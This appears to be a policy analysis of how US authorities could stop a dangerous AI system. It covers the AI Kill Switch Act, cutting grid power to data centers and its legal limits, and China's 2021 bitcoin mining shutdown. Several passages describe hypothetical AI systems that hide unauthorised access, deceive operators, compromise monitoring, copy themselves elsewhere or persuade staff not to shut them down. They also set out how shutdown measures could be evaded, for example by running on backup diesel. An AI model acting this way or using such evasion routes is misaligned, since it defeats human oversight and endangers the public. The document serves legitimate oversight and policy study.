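The AI Kill Switch Act would not let a president stop all large training runs as a precaution. The Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and can then give orders only to the company concerned. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the part of the bill about what companies must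 be able to do, but the part about emergency orders requires an incident that has already happened.

The listed actions are also the wrong ones for a pause, because they stop inference and cut off users but do not include halting a training run. An order to "shut down" a technology might cover further training of the same model, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a successor that did not yet exist. A developer could obey an order in full and use the freed chips to train its next model.

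A Secretary determined to get around these limits could try issuing a separate order to each major developer. The bill defines concealment and unintended goals so broadly that officials might find a qualifying incident at every one. But each order would have to be proportionate to its own incident, and the companies could challenge each one in court. The resulting pause would be fragile, and it would not bind developers abroad.

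### The arguments over the bill

Lieu concedes that the government stopped Anthropic's models without his bill. His best argument is that it had to improvise, using a trade rule that defined no risk thresholds and offered no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. His supporters add that no law requires a company to be able to stop its own system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues in the press release that a reliable off switch would even help sales, because customers in high-stakes markets would trust the product more.

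Thierer doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The consultations and the 15-day reporting period support his view, although officials could probably still limit a long attack if they learned of it early. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and then stop competing to exceed it. This has happened in other industries, but there is currently no federal requirement at all.

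The same article's comparison with drones is weaker. Reason argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back the American commercial drone industry while China's came to dominate the market. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require approval before training or releasing a model. A company would have to maintain an off switch and report incidents, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes. Thierer is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems. This limits the reach of a bill meant for domestic emergencies, but it would be a much more serious flaw if Congress tried to use the same law for a lasting pause.

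The danger of abuse deserves more weight than the sponsors give it. Thierer calls a mandated kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article in Reason also cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly over concerns that central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The new bill is narrower because it works company by company and allows judicial review. But after an incident, a Secretary could order the suspension of accounts or patterns of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the product's terms of service. An official could use that wording to target people for using a model in ways the official disliked. Requiring a link between the suspended accounts and the incident would remove much of the temptation to do so.

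The Washington Examiner essay *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a compulsory switch would create new security risks for infrastructure on which the American economy depends, and that regulators should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The worry is reasonable, because if hospitals, banks and power companies rely on one model, a hacker or a mistaken official who can trigger its shutdown can disrupt all of them. The bill partly addresses this by leaving each company in control of its own switch and telling regulators to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but it sets no security standard for the switches.

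The essay opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A legal order to shut it down would be useless, because the company would already be trying to do so. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says in Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* that a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it. Neither objection shows that today's companies can do without an off switch, but both suggest that the authorities would need a way to stop the machines that doesn't depend on the developer's software or staff.

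### Its chances in Congress

At the start of December 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's legislation-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed 12 cosponsors in October, of whom only Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida were Republicans. It recorded no roll-call votes.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new members. The timing made this difficult. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) described Congress as occupied with keeping the government funded, and most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026) notes that any bill not passed before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 must start again.

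It might then start from a better position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. President Trump could still veto the bill. Democrats also disagree with industry over whether federal AI rules should replace state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would accept federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. If party leaders added the shutdown power to a larger AI bill, that dispute could stall it.

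A similar proposal had already stalled in the Senate. In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the chamber to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy's version would have let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected anyway. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying that another study would only add delay.

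This was one senator's objection, not a vote on the merits, so the bill may have had more support than the result suggests. But the split between two Republicans was typical. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers are "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties.

Passing a law would not by itself prepare the government to use it. According to The Rio Times, the nominee for CISA director was still awaiting a Senate vote in December. A funding dispute also shut parts of the Department of Homeland Security from 14 February to 30 April, the longest funding lapse on record for a federal department. The department would probably keep its emergency staff at work in another lapse, but writing technical rules within 90 days would be much harder.

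### The White House, the states and the voters

The Trump administration has used a shutdown power without asking Congress for a new one. In Axios, Scribner (2026) quotes the president as saying that we "always have something to stop them". On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord which, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. It could improve a company's readiness to stop its own systems, but it would give officials no authority over a company that refused to do so.

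The polling that supporters cite is favourable but limited. Lieu's office says the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, found that 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, want companies to guarantee that they can shut their systems down. Voters lose nothing from a guaranteed off switch until someone uses it, so support for letting the government use it could be lower, and support for a long pause lower still, especially among people whose work depends on the models.

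State governments have restricted data centers rather than AI models. New York froze new large data centers in July 2026, and Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August. Neither state closed a running site, so chips already in use could keep training or serving models. A freeze mostly hurts companies and towns that were counting on future projects. Closing an operating data center would also cut off its current customers, and its owner would have a much stronger claim for compensation. The two actions are evidence that states with very different politics will slow the growth of data centers, but they are little evidence of whether either state would shut down a running one.

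## Cutting electricity to data centers in the United States

If a developer's staff cannot or will not obey a shutdown order, officials could try to have the utility cut the data center's electricity from outside the building. A utility can open a large customer's circuit breaker in well under a second. But most data centers have on-site power, and American law gives officials no clear right to order a utility to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing.

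### What happens when the grid supply stops

Even a brief dip in voltage can crash a server, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and their machines. *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the common types. Some sites have large central units, each with a bank of batteries that supports 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) of equipment. Others put a small battery unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third type uses a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

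Batteries take over instantly, but they aren't sized to run the site for long. If the grid voltage recovers within a fraction of a second, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually switches the load back to the grid. If the outage continues, the batteries keep the servers running until the backup generators start. The generators also have to run the cooling equipment, because chips without cooling soon overheat and shut down.

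Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* reports that many data centers and factories have tens of industrial diesel generators. After a grid cut, the operator can run these for as long as the engines work and fuel trucks arrive, so shutting down the data center could take a long time unless the authorities also stop the deliveries or shut down the generators.

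### How long a 100 MW site could last

Take a site that draws 100 MW including cooling, enough for roughly 100,000 AI chips of the 2022 generation. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns some 40% of it into electricity. Each kilowatt-hour of electricity therefore takes about a quarter of a litre, which gives:

hours of operation = litres of fuel ÷ (load in kilowatts × 0.25)

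At full load the site burns 25,000 litres an hour. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, or 300,000 litres here. Running for 48 hours would take 1.2 million litres. A large American road tanker carries about 34,000 litres, enough for 82 minutes, so the site would need about 18 deliveries a day to run indefinitely.

The operator can also make the fuel last longer by switching off some of the machines:

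| Load kept running | With 300,000 litres | With 1.2 million litres |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 12 hours | 2 days |
| 50 MW | 1 day | 4 days |
| 10 MW | 5 days | 20 days |
| 1 MW | 50 days | 200 days |

These figures are rough because engines differ and need maintenance, but they show why a power cut affects training and inference differently. A large training run needs most of the site. Its developer would probably save a copy of the half-trained model and stop, since it could resume later and would gain little by burning diesel. Some training sites may have little backup power for the same reason, and a cut would stop training there immediately. But many copies of a finished model could run on the thousand or so chips that 1 MW supports. A determined operator, or an AI system that controlled the building's equipment, could keep them running for weeks after a grid cut.

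Cutting the grid connection would not shut down a site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines. At the same 40% efficiency, a 100 MW plant burns about 25,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, too much for most sites to store. Closing the pipeline valve would stop the turbines quickly, unless they could also burn diesel from a tank. But the valve belongs to a gas company, which operates under different rules from the electric utility. Officials would need to know in advance how each site gets its power, since some combine the grid, turbines, batteries and diesel.

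### The data centers that left Virginia's grid

Accidents have already tested the backup systems on a large scale. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. Automatic controls kept trying to restore the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Demand on the grid dropped by about 1,500 MW, and NERC found that the entire drop came from data centers. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* places the event in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

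These customers' own controls, not the utility, had moved them to backup power. Many of the sites used a scheme that counts disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, takes the site off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a presentation for NERC, counted about 60 separate data-center loads of 2 to 85 MW.

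*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports another such event on 17 February 2025, when about 40 Virginia data centers switched to backup power together after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. NERC's chief engineer put the loss of load at 1,800 MW.

The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives an account from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. A cable pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

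*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. This is strong evidence that many sites would keep running through the first hour of a power cut, but much weaker evidence about the second or third day, because none of the Virginia outages lasted long enough to test how operators would refuel while the authorities tried to stop them.

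The accidents also show the risk of cutting power to many sites at once. When a large load suddenly disconnects, power plants briefly produce too much electricity, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, an initial 2,970 MW drop in demand on the PJM grid raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect about a minute later. PJM brought supply and demand back within permitted limits in about nine minutes. Disconnecting one 100 MW site would cause a much smaller disturbance, but grid operators would want to disconnect and reconnect dozens of sites in stages.

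### The Energy Department's orders in 2026

The federal government spent much of 2026 preparing to move data centers off the grid, to prevent blackouts rather than to stop AI development. Large customers would generate their own electricity. The legal basis was section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department issue temporary orders during an electricity emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events from 2000 to 1 October 2026 in which the department used this power, 23 of them related to weather.

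On 24 January 2026, during a winter storm, the department gave such an order to ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. ERCOT could direct backup generation at data centers and other large customers to run, but only as a last resort before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page on the case. At this alert level, the highest, grid operators start rolling blackouts or are about to. PJM received a similar order two days later, and others followed in May, June, July and September. In late July the department also issued one for the Southwest Power Pool, which covers 14 states. That order did not require backup generators to start immediately, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026).

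The October order came after PJM warned of unusually high demand for the season while many power plants were closed for maintenance. PJM applied for the order on 11 October and the department issued it the next day (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*). The order ran from 13 to 16 October. PJM told customers in its *Operations Update* (2026) that it could now direct data centers and other large loads onto backup generation "if necessary".

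PJM apparently never called on the backup generators because it never came close to an Alert 3, according to the energy blogger kilovar1959 in *The October Tell*. There is firmer evidence that backup generation has run under such orders in Florida. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that it did so during a cold spell in February, but does not specify whether the generators were at data centers.

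Even if PJM had used the October order in full, no AI model would have stopped, because the servers would have switched to another power source, as they did in the Virginia accidents. Moving a site to backup power helps a grid operator that is short of electricity, but it does not help a government stop the computing.

The orders are still evidence of how quickly the Department of Energy can act and what equipment it can reach. The department answered PJM's requests of May, July and October within a day, and one in September on the same day. Its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued in May, was addressed to the backup generators as well as to PJM. The request behind its *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) covered batteries and generators with no connection to the grid. The federal government has therefore already claimed authority over equipment on the customer's side of the meter, though so far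 it has used that authority only to turn generators on. It would need to control this equipment to shut down a site completely.

### Laws for cutting data centers first

Texas has gone further towards making data centers easy to disconnect. Its Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, applies to customers of 75 MW or more that join the state's grid after that year. Before they connect, they and their utility must install whatever equipment the utility needs to curtail them during rolling blackouts. In a less severe emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, can give large customers with enough backup generation reasonable notice and then tell them to use it or reduce their demand.

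Oregon's utility regulators approved a related rule in November 2026. Kiến Thức's *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện* (2026) reports that Pacific Power will be able to reduce or cut supply to data centers before other customers when extreme weather overloads the system. The rule covers new data centers and large expansions and should take effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal authority to curtail data centers remains unsettled. The grid operator PJM proposed letting large customers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to curtailment ahead of grid emergencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, rejected the plan on 9 October. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes FERC's finding that the proposal would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates". Utilities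 mostly serve data centers as retail customers under state rules, so a federal official who tried to cut one off would be acting in an area that FERC itself considers the states' responsibility.

FERC approved a registry of PJM's large loads (50 MW or more) that will record each site's location and power supply. NERC is drafting rules to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, expressly including those used for AI training. In an emergency, these lists could save hours of searching for the right building and the right person to call.

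None of these rules lets a utility cut off a data center because its computers are dangerous. They address electricity shortages, and most would let the site keep running on its own generators. But the Texas equipment would work just as well for another purpose if a legislature authorised it. Building remote disconnection into a new site is much easier than improvising it at an old one during an attack.

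### Brown University's ladder of responses

The most detailed study of this problem comes from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. Colgan and colleagues, mostly political scientists, ask how American officials could stop an AI system after its operator loses control of it. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the top.

| Step | Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
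|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its access | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, or its systems are compromised |
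| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the site from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies must act, and they may miss a connection |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The sixth step matters only if the others fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system no longer responds. The system might have compromised the tools for monitoring and stopping it, or officials might not agree in time that anyone has lost control. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could cause several of these failures itself, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise give the order. Planners should therefore not multiply the probabilities of the failures as if they were independent.

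One argument for a power cut rests on a middle-range scenario. A mid-sized company builds an autonomous agent on a model licensed from a developer and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to many organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and hides this from the company. The developer cannot shut the agent down because it does not control the rented machines. The scenario stops short of a threat to civilisation because officials might quickly set aside legal obstacles in an emergency that severe.

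In this scenario, cutting the power has a real chance of helping because the danger is serious, the machines are in a known place and the agent cannot quickly restart elsewhere. The last condition is the most likely to fail. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If officials took two days to obtain an order and the site had enough diesel to run for two more, the agent would have four days to move.

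The report lists five ways an order given today could fail. Officials might not be able to find the machines running the agent, since inference does not need a large site. A 20 MW data center, for example, would fall below the threshold for PJM's new registry. The site might also have its own power supply. The remaining problems are legal and institutional uncertainties.

Neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to a data center. If private companies won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and cutting the power is at best a weak backup. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle as primarily legal. The rules for the grid were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because its computers are causing harm thousands of miles away.

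This finding concerns legal authority, and companies sometimes obey orders whose legality is doubtful. Anthropic obeyed one within five hours in June 2026. A utility might also comply if the governor and the White House both called during a visible attack on hospitals. But it would be cutting off a customer that may have done nothing wrong, without knowing whether a court would later hold it liable for the damage. Colgan and colleagues are right that a government shouldn't count on a utility's manager taking that risk because of a phone call.

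### Testing the legal routes

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day of the request, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it.

Finding a legal claim to support the request is harder. A federal law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a continuing fraud, but it applies to a "person" violating the fraud statutes. In the Brown scenario, the company does not know what its agent is doing, and no American court has treated an AI system as a person capable of fraud. A state could argue that the site was a public nuisance, an old claim against activities that endanger the public, though judges might want expert evidence before applying it to software. An order against the company that rents the machines also might not bind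 the building's owner, and neither controls the utility.

Going to court may still be the best existing route, because a court can order the operator to switch off everything, including the generators. Prosecutors could shorten the wait by preparing the papers and identifying a judge in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a clearer claim against a large developer, but the Brown report criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

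Section 202(c) is faster, since the department can act without notice or a hearing. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* lists the grounds for an order: a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, of facilities, or of fuel or water for generating plants, "or other causes". An Energy Secretary might argue that "other causes" include a rogue AI, but courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and those all concern the supply of electricity.

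The remedies fit even less well. The law allows the department to require temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", which are all ways of getting power to people who need it. The department could perhaps argue that an order about delivery may also specify who gets no power, but that would be a novel use of the law.

A recent ruling makes such a reading riskier. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its retirement date. The court rejected the department's broad interpretation of "emergency" and, as Hayek reports, called the statute "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop". The department issued its first order for the plant in May 2025, so the plant stayed open for more than a year before the ruling. A government that wanted only a three-day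 stop might accept the risk of losing in court much later.

The utility would have less reason to accept it. The National Law Review says section 202(c) protects parties that comply with an order even if a court later overturns it. But the statute's wording ties this protection to violations of environmental law, such as running a dirty generator for longer than its permit allows, so a utility could not safely assume that it also covered a customer's claim for lost business.

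Another part of the Federal Power Act, section 215A, would be a better fit if the AI were attacking the grid. It lets the President declare a grid security emergency, including for a malicious electronic act, and the Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The measures must protect or restore the electricity infrastructure that the country most depends on. This could justify disconnecting a site that was the source of an attack on power plants, although lawyers could dispute whether an act that no human intended was malicious. Section 215A would not cover an AI that was attacking only hospitals or banks.

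The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President wide authority over property and transactions, but only when a threat comes wholly or largely from abroad and the property involves a foreign interest. Officials might be able to use it to stop a foreign customer from renting American servers, but it would ordinarily not cover an American company's agent running in an American building.

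The fifth step of the ladder corresponds to the emergency powers over networks in the Communications Act. During a national emergency, the President may close radio stations and similar transmitters. Closing facilities for wire communication, which would include the fibre cables into a data center, requires a proclamation of war or the threat of war. Cutting the cables would isolate the machines but leave them running. That might be enough to stop an agent that did its harm over the internet, if officials found every cable and wireless link. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for this step as ill-suited, untested or both.

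### Who else loses power

The Brown scenario takes place in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space. Cutting power to the whole building would stop every tenant's machines once the backup power ran out. The operator knows which tenant uses which equipment, so it could instead switch off only the circuits that serve the suspect racks. But if the operator is willing to do that, officials don't need the utility to cut the power.

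A large AI campus is easier to cut off than a small data center. It often has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without affecting the neighbours, and it may have only one or two tenants. A small data center may share a local power line with homes and shops. A crew can still disconnect it at its own equipment, but this takes longer than switching off the line from a control room. The crew must also make sure that the site's generators cannot send electricity back into the line, which could kill someone working on it in the belief that it is dead. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, one data center fed the broken line during the July 2026 event.

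The emergency orders suggest which services officials would want to protect. According to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026), October's order did not apply to the backup generators of critical facilities such as hospitals, 911 centers, air traffic control, national defense sites, water plants and gas pipelines. FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026) describes similar exemptions in January's order for Texas. These exemptions protect a hospital's own building but not patient records held on rented servers in a commercial data center, though the hospital may need those records just as urgently.

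Cutting off a whole region would be far more damaging. Dominion says in its presentation that the two Northern Virginia clusters have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW and carry 70% of the world's internet traffic. The presentation does not explain how Dominion arrived at the percentage, which may well be too high. Even a much smaller share would include banking, government and medical services whose users have nothing to do with AI. Large providers keep copies of important services in several regions, so some would keep running, but officials would not know in advance which ones.

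### Keeping a site dark and proving it

A power cut suits a long stop better than an emergency in one respect, because the time a site can keep running on diesel generators matters less over months. A 100 MW site would need about 18 million litres of diesel a month to run at full load, and officials would almost certainly notice the more than 500 tankers delivering it. Gas turbines are a more serious problem because they can run for years on a buried pipeline, so a pause that relied only on cutting grid power would reward companies for building their own power plants.

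Section 202(c) would be a poor basis for keeping sites closed that long. Every 90 days, the department may renew an order that conflicts with environmental law, but the September ruling makes a long emergency harder to defend. Congress or the states would need to pass a law limiting large AI sites' electricity and gas supply and their on-site generation. China's action against bitcoin miners in 2021 is the closest precedent for restricting electricity in this way.

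The utility's meter would be the easiest way to check whether a site had shut down, but it measures only the power taken from that connection. At 7:57 am on 22 July 2026, meters in Northern Virginia would have recorded a sudden fall of thousands of megawatts, although the data centers had only switched to another source of power. Showing that the machines are off would also require readings from the generators, turbines, batteries and any other power line, and a rival state would want to know that nobody had tampered with the meters.

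Thermal images can help show whether a data center is off. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site running at 100 MW must remove about 100 MW of heat through its cooling equipment. If diesel engines supply the electricity at 40% efficiency, they release another 150 MW of heat. Exhaust pipes and cooling units that stayed cold for several days would be good evidence that most of the site was off. An image taken an hour after the power cut would be less useful, since warm equipment takes time to cool.

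Neither method can easily rule out a small amount of computing. One megawatt is 1% of the site's normal load and could be mistaken for the power used by lighting, pumps and security equipment, but it would support about a thousand chips. Even if the site is drawing no power, someone may have copied the model's weights before the shutdown or moved some of the chips to another site.

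## China's closure of bitcoin mining in 2021

In 2021 China closed its bitcoin mines, mainly by telling power companies to stop supplying them. China then had more bitcoin mining than any other country, and the state owned most of the grid, so officials faced few of the legal obstacles that an American governor would face. The closure is the best available test of whether a government can keep an entire kind of computing switched off by controlling its electricity.

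### How mining works and why it resembles AI computing

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners around the world run computers that compete to add each new batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared record. The computers combine the block with a guessed number and run the result through a fixed formula called a hash function, whose output looks random. The first computer to get an output below a set target adds the block and earns new bitcoins for its owner. There is no known shortcut to guessing, so a miner's income depends on how many guesses its machines make each second. The total number of guesses per second across the network is called the hash rate. It is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses.

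Miners use chips that do almost nothing except compute this formula. They put thousands of machines containing these chips in warehouse-like buildings, usually where electricity is cheap. To a power company, a large mine looks much like an AI data center, and some Chinese mines called themselves data centers.

### From a committee in Beijing to the circuit breakers

On 21 May 2021 the Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading at a meeting chaired by Vice Premier Liu He. The official reason was to stop individual risks from spreading to the whole of society (Global Times, *China re-stresses crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading during high-level meeting*, 2021). The committee had not yet issued specific rules against mining, but Inner Mongolia had already begun asking the public to report miners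 (TechNode, 2021).

Provincial governments closed most of the mines. Caixin Global (2021) reports that Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan acted in the following weeks. Miners in Sichuan hoped to be spared because they ran largely on hydropower, while many mines elsewhere used coal power. But on 18 June, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau ordered electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining by 20 June, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*.

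The order named 26 companies that the State Grid, the main state-owned power company, had identified as likely miners. Power suppliers also had to search their own customer lists and immediately cut off any other mines they found. Local governments had to inspect their areas and report by 25 June, according to CoinDesk. In an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2021), a former miner said that they had "closed everything".

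Officials were able to close the 26 mines in two days partly because they had prepared. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* reports that earlier in June the energy bureau had asked local power companies how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the hydropower business. The 26 were also the easiest to find, because they had registered with the government and set up in approved industrial zones. Smaller mines that bought electricity privately from small power plants were harder to reach. The miners who had cooperated were the first to lose power, which gave the others a reason to stay hidden. Asking AI companies to declare their data centers could create the same incentive.

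The national rules came after most of the closures. On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a notice that it and ten other bodies had signed three weeks earlier. The notice banned new mines and required local governments to phase out existing ones. During the phase-out, miners would pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia set its surcharge at 1 yuan and Sichuan at 2 yuan, where businesses normally paid roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan for electricity. Banks had to stop lending to mines, and data-center operators had to sign promises not to mine.

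Beijing also changed the incentives of local officials. Some remote governments had welcomed mining for its revenue, as Fortune (2021) reported in May. Under the September notice, Beijing judged local governments' energy saving partly by whether they stopped new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Chinese courts later refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner cheated by a landlord or supplier could no longer count on them for help.

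Even so, the NDRC was still looking for industrial-scale mines in November, five months after the power cuts in Sichuan. CGTN's *China to further rectify virtual currency mining activities* (2021) reports that the agency planned to concentrate on those mines and on state-owned bodies involved in mining, so some of the mines that officials had missed apparently belonged to the state. Forkast adds that offenders could face punitive electricity prices.

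### How much computing stopped

Anyone can estimate the computing power of the whole bitcoin network from its public record. The software sets a difficulty, which determines how many guesses a block takes on average, and the record shows when each block arrived. This gives:

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average number of seconds between blocks

The software adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. If half the world's machines stop, blocks arrive every 20 minutes on average until the next adjustment. A normal day has about 144 blocks, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 8%, so a figure for one day is less reliable than an average over several weeks.

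The fall in hashrate in 2021 was much too large to be chance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, 37 days after the committee's statement. It describes the 193.64 EH/s reached on 21 December as an almost full recovery, which would put the June low about 70% below the level before the ban. Verdict, which also cites Cambridge's figures, reports a fall of up to 40%.

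The smaller figure is easier to believe as a measure of the ban's effect. China had 46% of the world's mining in April 2021, according to K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022), so even if every Chinese mine had closed, a fall of 70% would have required many machines elsewhere to stop too. The 70% figure probably comes from comparing a day with unusually few blocks to one with unusually many. A lasting fall of around 40% fits with most Chinese mines having stopped. So does an estimate from the state-run Global Times, relayed by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, that 90% of China's capacity closed.

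The worldwide effect was brief. Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021) reported that by early September the hash rate had risen as much as 55% from its low. It had almost fully recovered by late December, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

### Machines that moved abroad

Chinese miners rushed to find space for their machines in other countries. The United States gained the most. Mathis (2021) reports in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the U.S. share of the hash rate reached 35.4% at the end of August, more than double its April share. Kazakhstan's share rose from 7.3% in May to 18.1% in August, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022).

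This increase is partly arithmetic, because every other country's share goes up when China's machines stop. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from about 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. The ban gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. When Chinese machines went offline, Bitcoin's software lowered the difficulty of mining, so every machine still running earned more bitcoins for the same electricity.

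The ban did not cause all of the shift. In *The Bitcoin Mining Backlash; Dogecoin’s Unhappy Inventor*, Miller cites Cambridge data showing that miners were leaving China before the restrictions of May and June. China's share had fallen from about 65% in April 2020 to 46% a year later. Some of the new American capacity would have appeared anyway, and nobody has counted the machines that were moved abroad.

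Kazakhstan could not support so much mining for long. Mining there peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, before repeated power outages and then a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began acting against unregistered sites.

### The share that came back

China's reported share of bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 22.3%, or 30.47 EH/s, making the country the world's second-largest miner again. Miners are very unlikely to have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the jump probably reflects how researchers locate the machines.

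Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and divides the income. Each machine connects to the pool over the internet, and its network address gives an approximate location. Four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance totals by country. The centre's figures are estimates from this sample of pools, and miners can distort them by connecting through a server in another country. Germany and Ireland had 3.06% and 1.97% of the reported total, although the centre knew of no meaningful mining in either.

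The centre thinks that many Chinese miners kept working through the summer, using foreign servers to hide their location, then grew more confident and switched to servers in China. They had a financial reason to switch, since a slow connection can make a miner lose a block. If this is right, the reported zero was wrong, and some of the computing that the data placed abroad that summer was still in China.

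The worldwide total of mining power is much harder to fake than the miners' locations, because every block requires real computation. The total shows that a great many machines stopped in June. The data cannot show how many of them were still in China or when they restarted.

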